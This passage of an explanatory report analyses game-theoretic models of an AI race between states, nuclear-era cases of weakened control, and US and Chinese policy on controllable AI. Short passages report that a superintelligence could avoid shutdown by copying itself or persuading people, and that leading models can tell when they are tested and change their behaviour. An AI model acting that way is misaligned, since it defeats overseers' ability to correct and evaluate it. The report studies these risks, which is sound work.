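If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where exp(*x*) is 2.718 raised to the power *x*. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(*B*), where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

Let *P* be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, it should pause too once *C* reaches:

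*W*(1 − exp(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1

If its rival races, it should pause only once *C* reaches:

*sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1

In a winner-takes-all race between two equal rivals, with *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *B* = 1.5, a state that races alone has an 82% chance of winning instead of 50%. A state should pause once *C* exceeds about 1.6 if its rival pauses, but only once *C* exceeds about 8.9 if its rival races. These results are new calculations from the formulas of Roussel and colleagues and do not appear in their paper.

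The thresholds are so far apart because pausing achieves much less against a rival that races. If the rival pauses, a state that also pauses lowers the risk of catastrophe from about 12% to zero. If the rival races, pausing lowers the risk only from 15% to about 12%, because the rival will probably win. It also cuts the state's own chance of a safe win from 42.5% to about 18%.

Suppose a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good. The state's expected payoffs are then:

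| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| State races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

The state would much prefer that both paused, but if it expects its rival to race, it should race as well.

Adding *C* to each payoff and dividing by 1 + *C* puts these results on the enmity scale and gives:

*e* = *W*/(1 + *C*)

The threshold of 1.6 corresponds to an enmity of about 0.39, and the threshold of 8.9 to about 0.10. A state facing a racing rival would therefore race even if it thought defeat was only slightly more than a tenth as bad as a disaster. It would be accepting a 15% risk of losing control, an outcome it considers far worse than defeat. Racing therefore does not show that a state prefers uncontrolled AI to defeat. No state in this model could have that preference, because *W* is at most 1 and *C* is a cost, so enmity never exceeds 1.

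Roussel and colleagues divide the possible situations into four "worlds", three of which apply to the equal rivals above. In "Preemption" (*C* below 1.6), both states race. In "Trust" (*C* between 1.6 and 8.9), both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. In "Safe Harmony" (*C* above 8.9), both pause.

"Subversion", in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, requires a gap between the rivals. Suppose the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. It gains little from racing, so it will pause whatever its rival does if *C* is above about 1.4. Racing against a pausing frontrunner raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so the laggard will race until *C* reaches about 3.6. Subversion therefore occurs when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. A state with a comfortable lead accepts less risk to stay ahead than one only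 just in front.

Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal rivals from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins. Even if both pause, one of them ends up with a safe superintelligence. A "pause" in this model is therefore more like a slow and careful race than a moratorium.

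The 15% risk comes from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. Such surveys show roughly how worried researchers are about AI in general, but not how much of the danger comes from racing. The model also depends on a pause removing all of the danger, which no survey can establish.

Changing the assumed risk has a surprising effect. The thresholds for equal rivals with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 become:

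| Risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins | Pause if rival pauses | Pause if rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | *C* above 2.9 | *C* above 5.2 |
| 15% | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 30% | *C* above 0.6 | *C* above 21.3 |

In the model, a more dangerous race makes a mutual pause easier to keep, but it also makes a state less willing to pause if its rival races. The second effect arises because a state gains speed in proportion to the safety it gives up, so a more reckless rival is also harder to beat. If careless work caused delays, or if many precautions took little time, a more reckless rival would not necessarily be harder to beat.

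Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They point to open letters, opinion polls, international summits and the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. These are signs of concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and keep racing. Polls on whether people worry about extinction also provide little information about *C*, which measures how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefits of winning.

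### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. States in a prisoner's dilemma would break an agreement not to race unless cheating would leave them worse off, while states in a trust dilemma mainly need reassurance that the other side is keeping the agreement.

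Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, show that the same model can produce either game. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If either country accelerates, both bear a shared cost *c*, which covers dangers such as uncontrolled AI and war. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a chance *x* of coming first, which is below 50%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

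(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and *x* is 20%. A country that accelerates alone then gains 1.8 before counting the shared harm. If that harm is 1, it will accelerate whatever the other country does, but if the harm is 3, it will hold back as long as the other does. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the full harm, so the other loses nothing by accelerating too.

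Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma and that the case for racing defeats itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to have it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If so, racing would give a state's rivals a reason to attack before it finished. If the system escaped control, it would be powerful enough to overwhelm any army, including that of the state that built it. The rapid progress needed for such a lead would also make losing control more likely, and the few people in charge of the system might be able to take over their own country.

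Governments that accepted all this would rather nobody built superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman illustrate these preferences with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 when both race, and 0 for holding back while the other races. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above about 11%. They conclude that even far from perfect ways of checking compliance could support an agreement.

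How much trust a state needs depends heavily on such numbers, though. When the rivals are equal in Roussel and colleagues' model, if *C* is 5, a state needs to be at least 20% confident that its rival will pause, but if *C* is 2, it needs to be at least 79% confident. Both cases are trust dilemmas, but states with a long history of hostility might reach 20% confidence and never reach 79%.

Katzke and Futerman also explain why a state that wants only to survive might still build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States considers these two outcomes equally bad (an enmity of 1), it will go ahead. If it expected China to keep control, and thought Chinese dominance was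 less than half as bad as losing control, going ahead would be the more dangerous choice. It might also be able to lower the 20% figure by reaching an agreement with China.

The two papers differ most over what happens if both sides hold back. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will certainly develop AGI, so a country that holds back may still come second. Katzke and Futerman think that if both sides hold back, nobody builds superintelligence, so neither has to live under a rival that has it.

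*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, models the choice to build advanced AI when the rival refrains. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone either gains the value of winning, *W*, or suffers a disaster of size *D*. It should refrain once the chance of disaster exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, it should refrain when that chance is above 10%. The harm of losing to a rival does not affect this threshold, because neither side loses when both refrain. That harm would matter a great deal if someone were going to build the system anyway.

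The papers also disagree about whether the danger of an AI system grows with the advantage of building it first. Abraham and colleagues treat the shared cost and the first-mover advantage as independent, but acknowledge that a link between them could change what countries do. Katzke and Futerman consider them closely linked, because the power that would make a system worth having under control would also make it very dangerous out of control. This is a good point, but it does not settle which game the states are in. A more powerful system also gives states more reason to fear a rival building it first, and if somebody is bound to build it, that fear could grow faster than the fear of losing control.

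### What the models leave out

In most of these models each state decides once, but real governments can change course as they learn more. Abraham and colleagues also examine a repeated game, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn returns on ordinary AI until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain if steady development brings higher returns in the meantime and if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. This suggests that an agreement could hold for years and then fail when AGI seems close. They cannot show this directly, because the chance of AGI in their model is the same in every round. Countries can also threaten to race forever if the other side cheats, but the threat works only if they can detect cheating.

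Other models also give states more chances to adjust. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that dangers that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In its model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, which would make it less reckless than the one-move models suggest.

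The models also assume that both sides agree about the costs. Suppose one of the equal rivals above puts *C* at 5 and the other puts it at 1. The less worried state will race regardless. The more worried one would join a mutual pause, but since its rival is racing and 5 is below its threshold of 8.9, it races too. Persuading its rival of the danger might make it safer than winning would, but the rival might suspect that the warning was meant to slow it down.

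Treating a state as a single decision-maker hides disagreements inside it. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government, for instance, also has to think about the next presidential election. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that an ageing leader might hope superintelligence would greatly extend their life. Such a leader would have a personal reason to hurry, which is missing from most models of national interest.

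The race also involves more than two states. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually make a race more dangerous, but can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. A pact between two leading states could also fail if each feared a third.

In all the models described in detail here, a state can respond to a dangerous rival only by changing how it develops its own AI. It cannot sabotage the rival's project, deny the rival chips or help it with safety. A state with those options might accept less risk in its own programme, because it could slow its rival down instead of trying to outrun it.

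## When have states accepted weaker control for fear of a rival?

States have accepted weaker control over nuclear weapons when they feared that a rival would get the bomb first or strike before they could respond. The risks they took were small or poorly known, and they often tightened control again later. In four of the best-documented cases, no government chose certain ruin over defeat.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

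In the summer of 1942, a small group of American physicists met in Berkeley, California, to study how to build nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned.

The group's leader, Robert Oppenheimer, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that Compton later recalled thinking it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending humanity.

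The project went on because the physicists' calculations reassured them. Hans Bethe, who later ran the project's theoretical division, described the episode in a 1991 interview that John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe quickly found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and Emil Konopinski then studied it in more detail. Hot air loses energy as radiation faster than fusing nuclei can supply it, so the fire would go out. A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, found that the energy loss exceeds the supply at any temperature.

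Compton may nevertheless have thought he was accepting some risk. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that he had been prepared to stop the test if the chance of global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. (Horgan gives one in three million.) Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that no calculation in the 1946 report could have produced such a number. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that Buck misunderstood Compton, but Kent thinks Compton would have corrected such a serious error.

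If three in a million really was Compton's limit, it was not very cautious. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that risk meant about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Kent estimates that a limit consistent with official policy on radiation hazards would be about one in a million billion per year.

Fear of a German bomb drove the project in 1942, but it cannot explain why the Americans went ahead with the first test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. Germany had given up any large-scale attempt to build a bomb back in 1942 and had surrendered more than two months before the test. By then, most physicists were confident that the test would not ignite the atmosphere. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) reports that General Leslie Groves, the project's director, was annoyed at first but later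 decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves.

German leaders had heard a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain that a chain reaction could be kept under control. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the earth turning into a glowing star. But Speer also wrote that Hitler already saw little profit in nuclear fission, so the danger may not have affected his decision much.

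Ord's main criticism of the American decision is that a handful of scientists made it in secret. Nobody outside the project checked their work, and they had a strong motive to find that the bomb was safe. In 1954, their successors expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Ord therefore doubts that the chance of a major error in the wartime calculations was below 1%. The wartime scientists seem to have accepted this risk without estimating it.

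### The always/never problem

A country that relies on nuclear weapons for deterrence wants them always to work when its leaders order their use and never to go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. If only one person can authorise a launch, an enemy can prevent retaliation by killing that person or cutting their communications. Giving the same power to twenty commanders makes retaliation more certain, but any of them might misread a situation or disobey orders.

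Fear of a rival makes it seem more urgent that nuclear weapons always work when needed. A government that expects a surprise attack on its capital has to decide in advance who will act if its leaders are dead. Putting readiness first raises the risk of accidental or unauthorised use, and that added risk may go unnoticed for years because most mistakes do not lead to an explosion.

### Eisenhower's advance instructions

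President Dwight Eisenhower allowed some American commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him first, an arrangement known as predelegation. It began in the mid-1950s with weapons for defending the United States against bombers, according to Burr's (2001) edited collection of declassified documents. National policy at the time, set out in *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"* (Wellerstein, 2020), reserved the decision for the president but let him give permission in advance.

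In late 1959 Eisenhower approved wider instructions giving top commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive, which obtained the documents, described them in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The main fear was that a Soviet first strike would kill the president or cut him off. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* quotes one condition from the instructions, that "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and responsible defence officials.

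Eisenhower limited commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons. A February 1957 draft, held by the online archive The President and the Bomb, restricted them to the size and number of weapons and the military targets that were necessary, and required them to report any use to the president immediately. According to the National Security Archive, presidents were willing to permit almost automatic use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere.

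These limits depended on commanders judging the situation correctly under attack. The air defences alone included thousands of nuclear weapons, and the National Security Archive (2010) describes their deployment as potentially dangerous because of predelegation. A commander trying to follow orders might have started a nuclear war by mistaking a false alarm for a raid, or a broken telephone line for the destruction of Washington.

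Presidents Kennedy and Johnson appear to have kept the instructions. Notes of a White House meeting in October 1968 describe standing orders for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had died or disappeared in an attack. The orders applied whichever country was responsible, even if the attack was accidental or conventional. Johnson approved changes that limited retaliation to the attacker and ruled out a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

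Kennedy had already tightened control in another way in June 1962, when he ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. A crew could not arm a weapon without the right code. In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases had found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, sometimes guarded by a single American sentry.

The locks spread to other weapons over the following decades, but some officers worried that codes might not arrive in time. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to zeros until the 1970s, which would have made the locks useless. The Air Force denied it. The Navy did not put comparable controls on its submarine missiles until the 1990s, partly because a hidden submarine might not be able to receive a code.

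No commander used a nuclear weapon under Eisenhower's instructions, but that does not show that the risk was tiny, because no one knows how close any commander came and the most dangerous conditions never arose. Sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of predelegation still existed in 1998.

### The Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. Soviet leaders and the General Staff feared that missiles from submarines or western Europe could hit Moscow within minutes. Work began in the 1970s, and the system entered service in 1985 after a full test in November 1984.

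David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws partly on the Soviet officer Valery Yarynich, describes how the Soviet system worked. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on. It would then check whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and whether the links to the General Staff had failed. If both had happened, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch special missiles that would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the rest of the nuclear force.

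Accounts differ on whether a launch required those officers to act. According to Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. In interviews with American researchers in the early 1990s, some former Soviet officials described a system that sensors could trigger without human involvement, while others said the military had rejected that idea. Few technical documents are public, so outsiders cannot settle the question. Rendall and colleagues call the dead hand a precedent for automating launch decisions, but if Hoffman is right, it automated only the steps before the final decision.

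Even the less automatic version meant a serious loss of control. The officers in the bunker would have had no contact with their leaders and very little information beyond what the system gave them. They could have ordered a strike that killed tens of millions of people in retaliation for an attack they had not seen.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter also made war less likely. Leaders who trusted it would not have to fire as soon as a warning appeared, knowing their country could still retaliate if the warning was real. This benefit is plausible, since false warnings did occur, but it depended on leaders remembering and trusting the system in the few minutes they had to decide.

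Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions may appeal most to weaker states that are falling further behind. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a state that feared for its deterrent might still see some advantage in automation.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

A state can also give up some control deliberately to put pressure on a rival. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would destroy both sides. A state can more credibly threaten to do something that *might* lead to war, such as sending troops into a tense area where an officer could panic. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

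Suppose a challenger wants to seize a city and a defender wants to keep it. The defender thinks war would be ten times as bad as losing the city, so it would accept up to a 10% risk of war to avoid losing it. The challenger thinks war would be 19 times as bad as gaining the city would be good, so it should back down if the risk is above 5%. If the defender's only option were to threaten certain war, the challenger would assume it was bluffing. But if the defender can create a 7% risk of war, the threat is believable and frightening enough to make the challenger back down.

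Incomplete control is useful here because the defender only has to start a process that it might fail to stop, rather than choose war at the last moment. The risk must also at least fall if the challenger backs down, because otherwise the challenger gains nothing by giving in. If both sides try the same tactic, each may raise the risk, expecting the other to yield first.

Eisenhower's instructions and Perimeter do not fit Schelling's theory well, because both were secret, and an enemy cannot respond to a danger it does not know about. Their main purpose was to make retaliation more certain, and leaders accepted weaker control to achieve this. The theory better fits public confrontations, such as the crises over Berlin and Cuba, in which both sides could see that they might lose control of events.

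### The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control atomic energy, including the mines and plants needed to make bombs. The plan built on a report by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, but the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the United Nations, made the terms tougher. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were in place.

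The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, then set up controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. When the UN commission voted on the American plan in December, ten countries supported it and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet agreement, the plan had practically no chance of taking effect.

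Stalin's decision on the Baruch Plan was the one that mattered, and he had already ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. The plan would have required his country to accept foreign inspectors and give up that programme while the United States still had its bombs and the knowledge of how to make them. The Soviets also expected the new authority to have a majority friendly to the United States. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway emphasises Stalin's belief that Hiroshima had upset the balance of power and that a Soviet bomb would restore it.

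This case involves a different kind of control from the others. Stalin kept his control of Soviet weapons but gave up the possibility of joint control of the technology by rival states, preferring that each state control its own. That made an arms race more likely, along with the accidents and miscalculations that came with it.

The Americans also put their own control first, refusing to give up their bombs until they were sure of everyone else. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe find that radical plans for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". Each government could propose a plan that it expected the other to refuse.

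An earlier proposal might have had a better chance. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted to make the Soviets partners in the project before the bomb was finished, but Winston Churchill blocked the idea. Ord notes that the partnership would have given away relatively little, because Soviet spies had already obtained the most important secrets. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have cooperated.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Governments later gained some shared control through the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But the existing nuclear powers kept their weapons under both, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 warheads.

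### How well does the comparison fit AI?

The nuclear cases show that fear of a rival can lead governments to accept risks they have not measured. They are much weaker evidence of whether a government would accept a large, known risk of losing control of AI. On the enmity scale, a state would accept a three-in-a-million risk of ruin for a 1% chance of winning if its enmity were above about 0.0003, as it would be for almost any state at war. It would accept a 10% risk of ruin for the same chance only if its enmity were above about 0.91.

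Past risks are also easy to underestimate because the world survived them. If the atmosphere had caught fire, nobody would be alive to study the decision. Rendall and colleagues think the absence of nuclear war has made states complacent, so they act as if deterrence will work forever. If an AI project's early systems behaved well, they could encourage the same complacency.

The four decisions do not fit the models of rational states well either. Zaidi and Dafoe describe policymaking on atomic energy as more "muddling through" than careful strategy. A government might come to accept a serious risk from AI through many small decisions, without ever comparing loss of control with defeat by a rival.

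Once governments decided to tighten control over nuclear weapons, they could usually do so. Johnson could change an order, and engineers could put a lock on a warhead. Advanced AI, unlike a warhead, might resist attempts to control it. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could avoid being switched off by copying itself to other computers or persuading people to leave it running. A state that relaxed control during a race, planning to restore it afterwards, might be unable to do so.

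This would also make an uncontrolled AI a poor tool for the bargaining Schelling described. A government could threaten to rush its AI project unless its rival made concessions, and the rival might take the danger seriously. But if the system escaped, a concession would no longer end the danger. The rival might also be unable to judge the size of the risk, so it could respond by racing instead of backing down.

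Like an uncontrolled superintelligence, a large nuclear war could harm everyone, because smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests. But a single unauthorised nuclear explosion would not normally threaten humanity unless it led to a wider war, whereas a single failure to control a superintelligence might.

The fear of igniting the atmosphere is the closest of the four comparisons, because a single test could have killed everyone. The decision-makers also had better evidence than in the other three cases. They understood the physics well enough to show why the fire would go out, though they still might have made a mistake. Nobody has a similarly strong argument that a superintelligence would remain under control.

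Ord suggests that the wartime scientists should have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, and another group to repeat the analysis independently. A government developing superintelligence could do the same, and might learn in time that its project was too dangerous. But if it kept the work secret, other countries would have to trust its conclusion even though a mistake could kill their people too.

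## Why do governments treat control of AI as a strategic asset?

Governments want control of advanced AI because they expect it to give them an advantage over rivals, better weapons and firmer political control at home. American officials mostly talk about staying ahead of China. Chinese leaders also want to lead, but their official language stresses political order and independence from foreign suppliers as well. Both governments tend to assume that whoever builds the most capable systems will be able to control them.

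### A lead over rivals

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was its top recommendation, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in The Obsolete Newsletter that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The commission wrote of "acquiring" AGI, and seems to have assumed that a state that had such a system could also direct it.

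The introduction to the Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the most economically and militarily. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reprinted much of the plan with its researchers' comments in *Noteworthy* (2025). Breaking Defense, a military news site, read the plan's introduction as describing a winner-take-all contest. But many of the gains the administration listed, such as new drugs, materials and sources of energy, would be worth having even if nobody built superintelligence.

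In September 2026, President Trump responded to AI executives' calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins". Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he worried about giving up America's edge over China and thought winning would help address the risks. The next day, in a post reprinted in Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that his administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He was talking about governing companies, which is different from directing their AI systems.

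Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much fuller case for a lead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagines billions of automated scientists, each smarter than any human, making a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough during an intelligence explosion.

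He also thinks a lead would make AI safer. A government that was well ahead could use up part of its lead by delaying for six months at a critical point, or by moving much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. He expects a government with only a two-month lead to keep racing. He considers an early treaty with China fanciful, because each side would be too tempted to break it. He thinks the United States should instead wait until it is clearly going to win, then offer China a deal. China would accept rules on safety and the spread of dangerous technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

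Suppose the extra safety work takes six months. A state two years ahead can do it and still be 18 months ahead, while a state two months ahead would end up four months behind. But if a few months could decide who dominates the world, even a state with a long lead would be giving up something very valuable. Leaders who had justified the race by saying that every month counts might also find it hard to accept a six-month delay.

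The leading country would also have to know how far ahead it was. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS says the United States has no ongoing capacity to identify strategic technologies and assess where it stands against its competitors. A government that cannot measure its lead may be afraid to give up any of it.

Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner takes too much for granted. He seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war while the United States was pulling ahead. He also assumes that the United States could then frighten China into accepting American safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. Aschenbrenner recognises part of this problem, warning that the temptation to strike first would be "tremendous". He proposes that the United States get so far ahead that China gives up, but the most dangerous period would be when China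 could see this coming.

Their other objection is that a lead improves safety only if the leading country chooses to use it for that purpose. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, and note that its cost-cutting drive in early 2025 targeted most of the federal employees who worked on AI, including on safety. A different president might behave differently, but a country that races now cannot know who will be in office when it has to decide how to use its lead.

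The American lead may already be too small for Aschenbrenner's plan. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. That is close to the lead Aschenbrenner thought would leave "no margin at all for safety". The true gap could be larger or smaller, since companies in both countries may have better unreleased models. Aschenbrenner expected that China could catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms.

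### Systems that follow orders

An AI weapon that doesn't do what its commander intends is a poor weapon, even if it is highly capable. If a navy's drones performed brilliantly in nine exercises but attacked a neutral ship in the tenth, the navy would probably keep them in port. Better control would let the navy use the abilities the drones already had.

The Trump administration uses this argument in its Action Plan, in a passage on three kinds of research:

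- Interpretability is the study of why a model produces a particular output.
- Control means keeping a system within limits even if nobody fully trusts it.
- Robustness is resistance to failure, including failures that an enemy tries to cause.

Developers often cannot explain their models' outputs, which makes the models hard to predict and therefore hard to use where lives are at stake. In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the Trump administration said it expected breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness to let the United States use AI more fully in national security. It recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, lead a programme on all three, and that government departments and universities organise a hackathon to look for weaknesses in AI systems. The plan could not itself order any department to act.

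Several research groups also want the government to use its buying power. Caleb Withers of CNAS thinks the security agencies should make clear to developers that they want interpretable, controllable systems. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has called for the government to favour interpretable AI when it buys systems, especially for high-stakes uses. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) stress that military AI must withstand unexpected failures and attacks by rival states.

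An AI system's robustness affects whether a rival can take control of it, as well as how reliable it is. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that clever inputs can manipulate today's leading systems. An enemy that could do this to a military system might turn it against its owner without stealing the weights.

Alignment research could give a state an advantage over a rival with equally capable models. If one army's planning system needed an officer to check every step and the other's did not, the second army could plan much faster. Civilian uses matter too. Janet Egan of CNAS warns that a large AI accident could destroy public trust and hold back the American AI industry, much as a couple of major accidents set back nuclear power.

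The military's interest in reliable systems may not protect it from the worst failures. Commanders will notice a system that disobeys in training and fix it or stop using it, but they may miss one that behaves well because it recognises a test. Rendall and colleagues report that leading models can often tell when people are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A state could therefore make its AI reliable enough for generals to depend on without solving this more dangerous problem.

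A state also has a reason to keep its alignment research secret if the results give it an advantage. But Rendall and colleagues argue that every state has a reason to share solutions to the alignment problem, because no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the coded locks on its nuclear weapons.

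AI is a harder case because safety techniques, unlike the locks, can make a rival's systems more useful. A government might try to share only the methods that help people stop a dangerous system and withhold those that help a system carry out long missions, but many methods would probably do both.

### Political order and independence in China

The Chinese government says AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". Xi Jinping used the phrase in April 2025 at a meeting of the Politburo, the senior officials who run the Communist Party, where he said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He also called for AI hardware and software that China itself controls, to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. He used the same Chinese word for "controllable" in both cases, and it can refer to how a system behaves or to whether a foreign power can cut off the supply.

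The Chinese Communist Party also wants AI to support its authority. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public-facing services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A company can break these rules if its system obeys a user who asks for forbidden content.

American policy also has a political side. The Trump administration's Action Plan recommended that federal agencies buy large language models only from developers whose systems are objective and free of "top-down ideological bias", and that government researchers test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Withers says that people disagree about what counts as bias, and that models often pick up leanings from their training data that no developer chose. Unlike the Chinese rules, which cover what companies may offer the public, the American rule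 covers what the government buys.

The Chinese Communist Party worries about what chatbots might say, so it has some reason to worry about AI systems that nobody can direct. In September 2025, Chinese authorities issued a new version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which treats loss of control as a danger. Beijing's "AI Plus" policy, announced in August 2025, sets targets for spreading AI through the economy, including more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. To meet those targets, the government needs dependable products more than a breakthrough to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner accepts that the party might decide AI threatens it and stifle the industry with regulation, but he would not count on it.

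Other evidence suggests less caution. Chinese companies have been leading publishers of open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once they are released. Withers wrote in 2025 that these models were ahead of American ones in capability and use. His colleague Michael Depp suggested that Americans release copies with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and censorship trained out. If others can do that, Beijing has given up much of its political control over these models abroad in return for influence and sales, and it would have just as little power to correct a more dangerous fault in them.

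The party's wish for control could also make powerful AI more tempting because, as Aschenbrenner points out, obedient robots would not stage a coup. A leader who feared disloyal officers might accept some danger from the machines to remove that threat. Would-be autocrats elsewhere face the same temptation.

China's experience with censorship may not help it control advanced AI. A company can train a chatbot to avoid forbidden subjects without learning how to stop an agent that has broken into someone else's servers. There is reasonable evidence that the Chinese government is cautious about the content AI produces for the Chinese public, but much less evidence that it would give up a more capable system because its engineers were unsure they could control it.

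### Is there a race to superintelligence?

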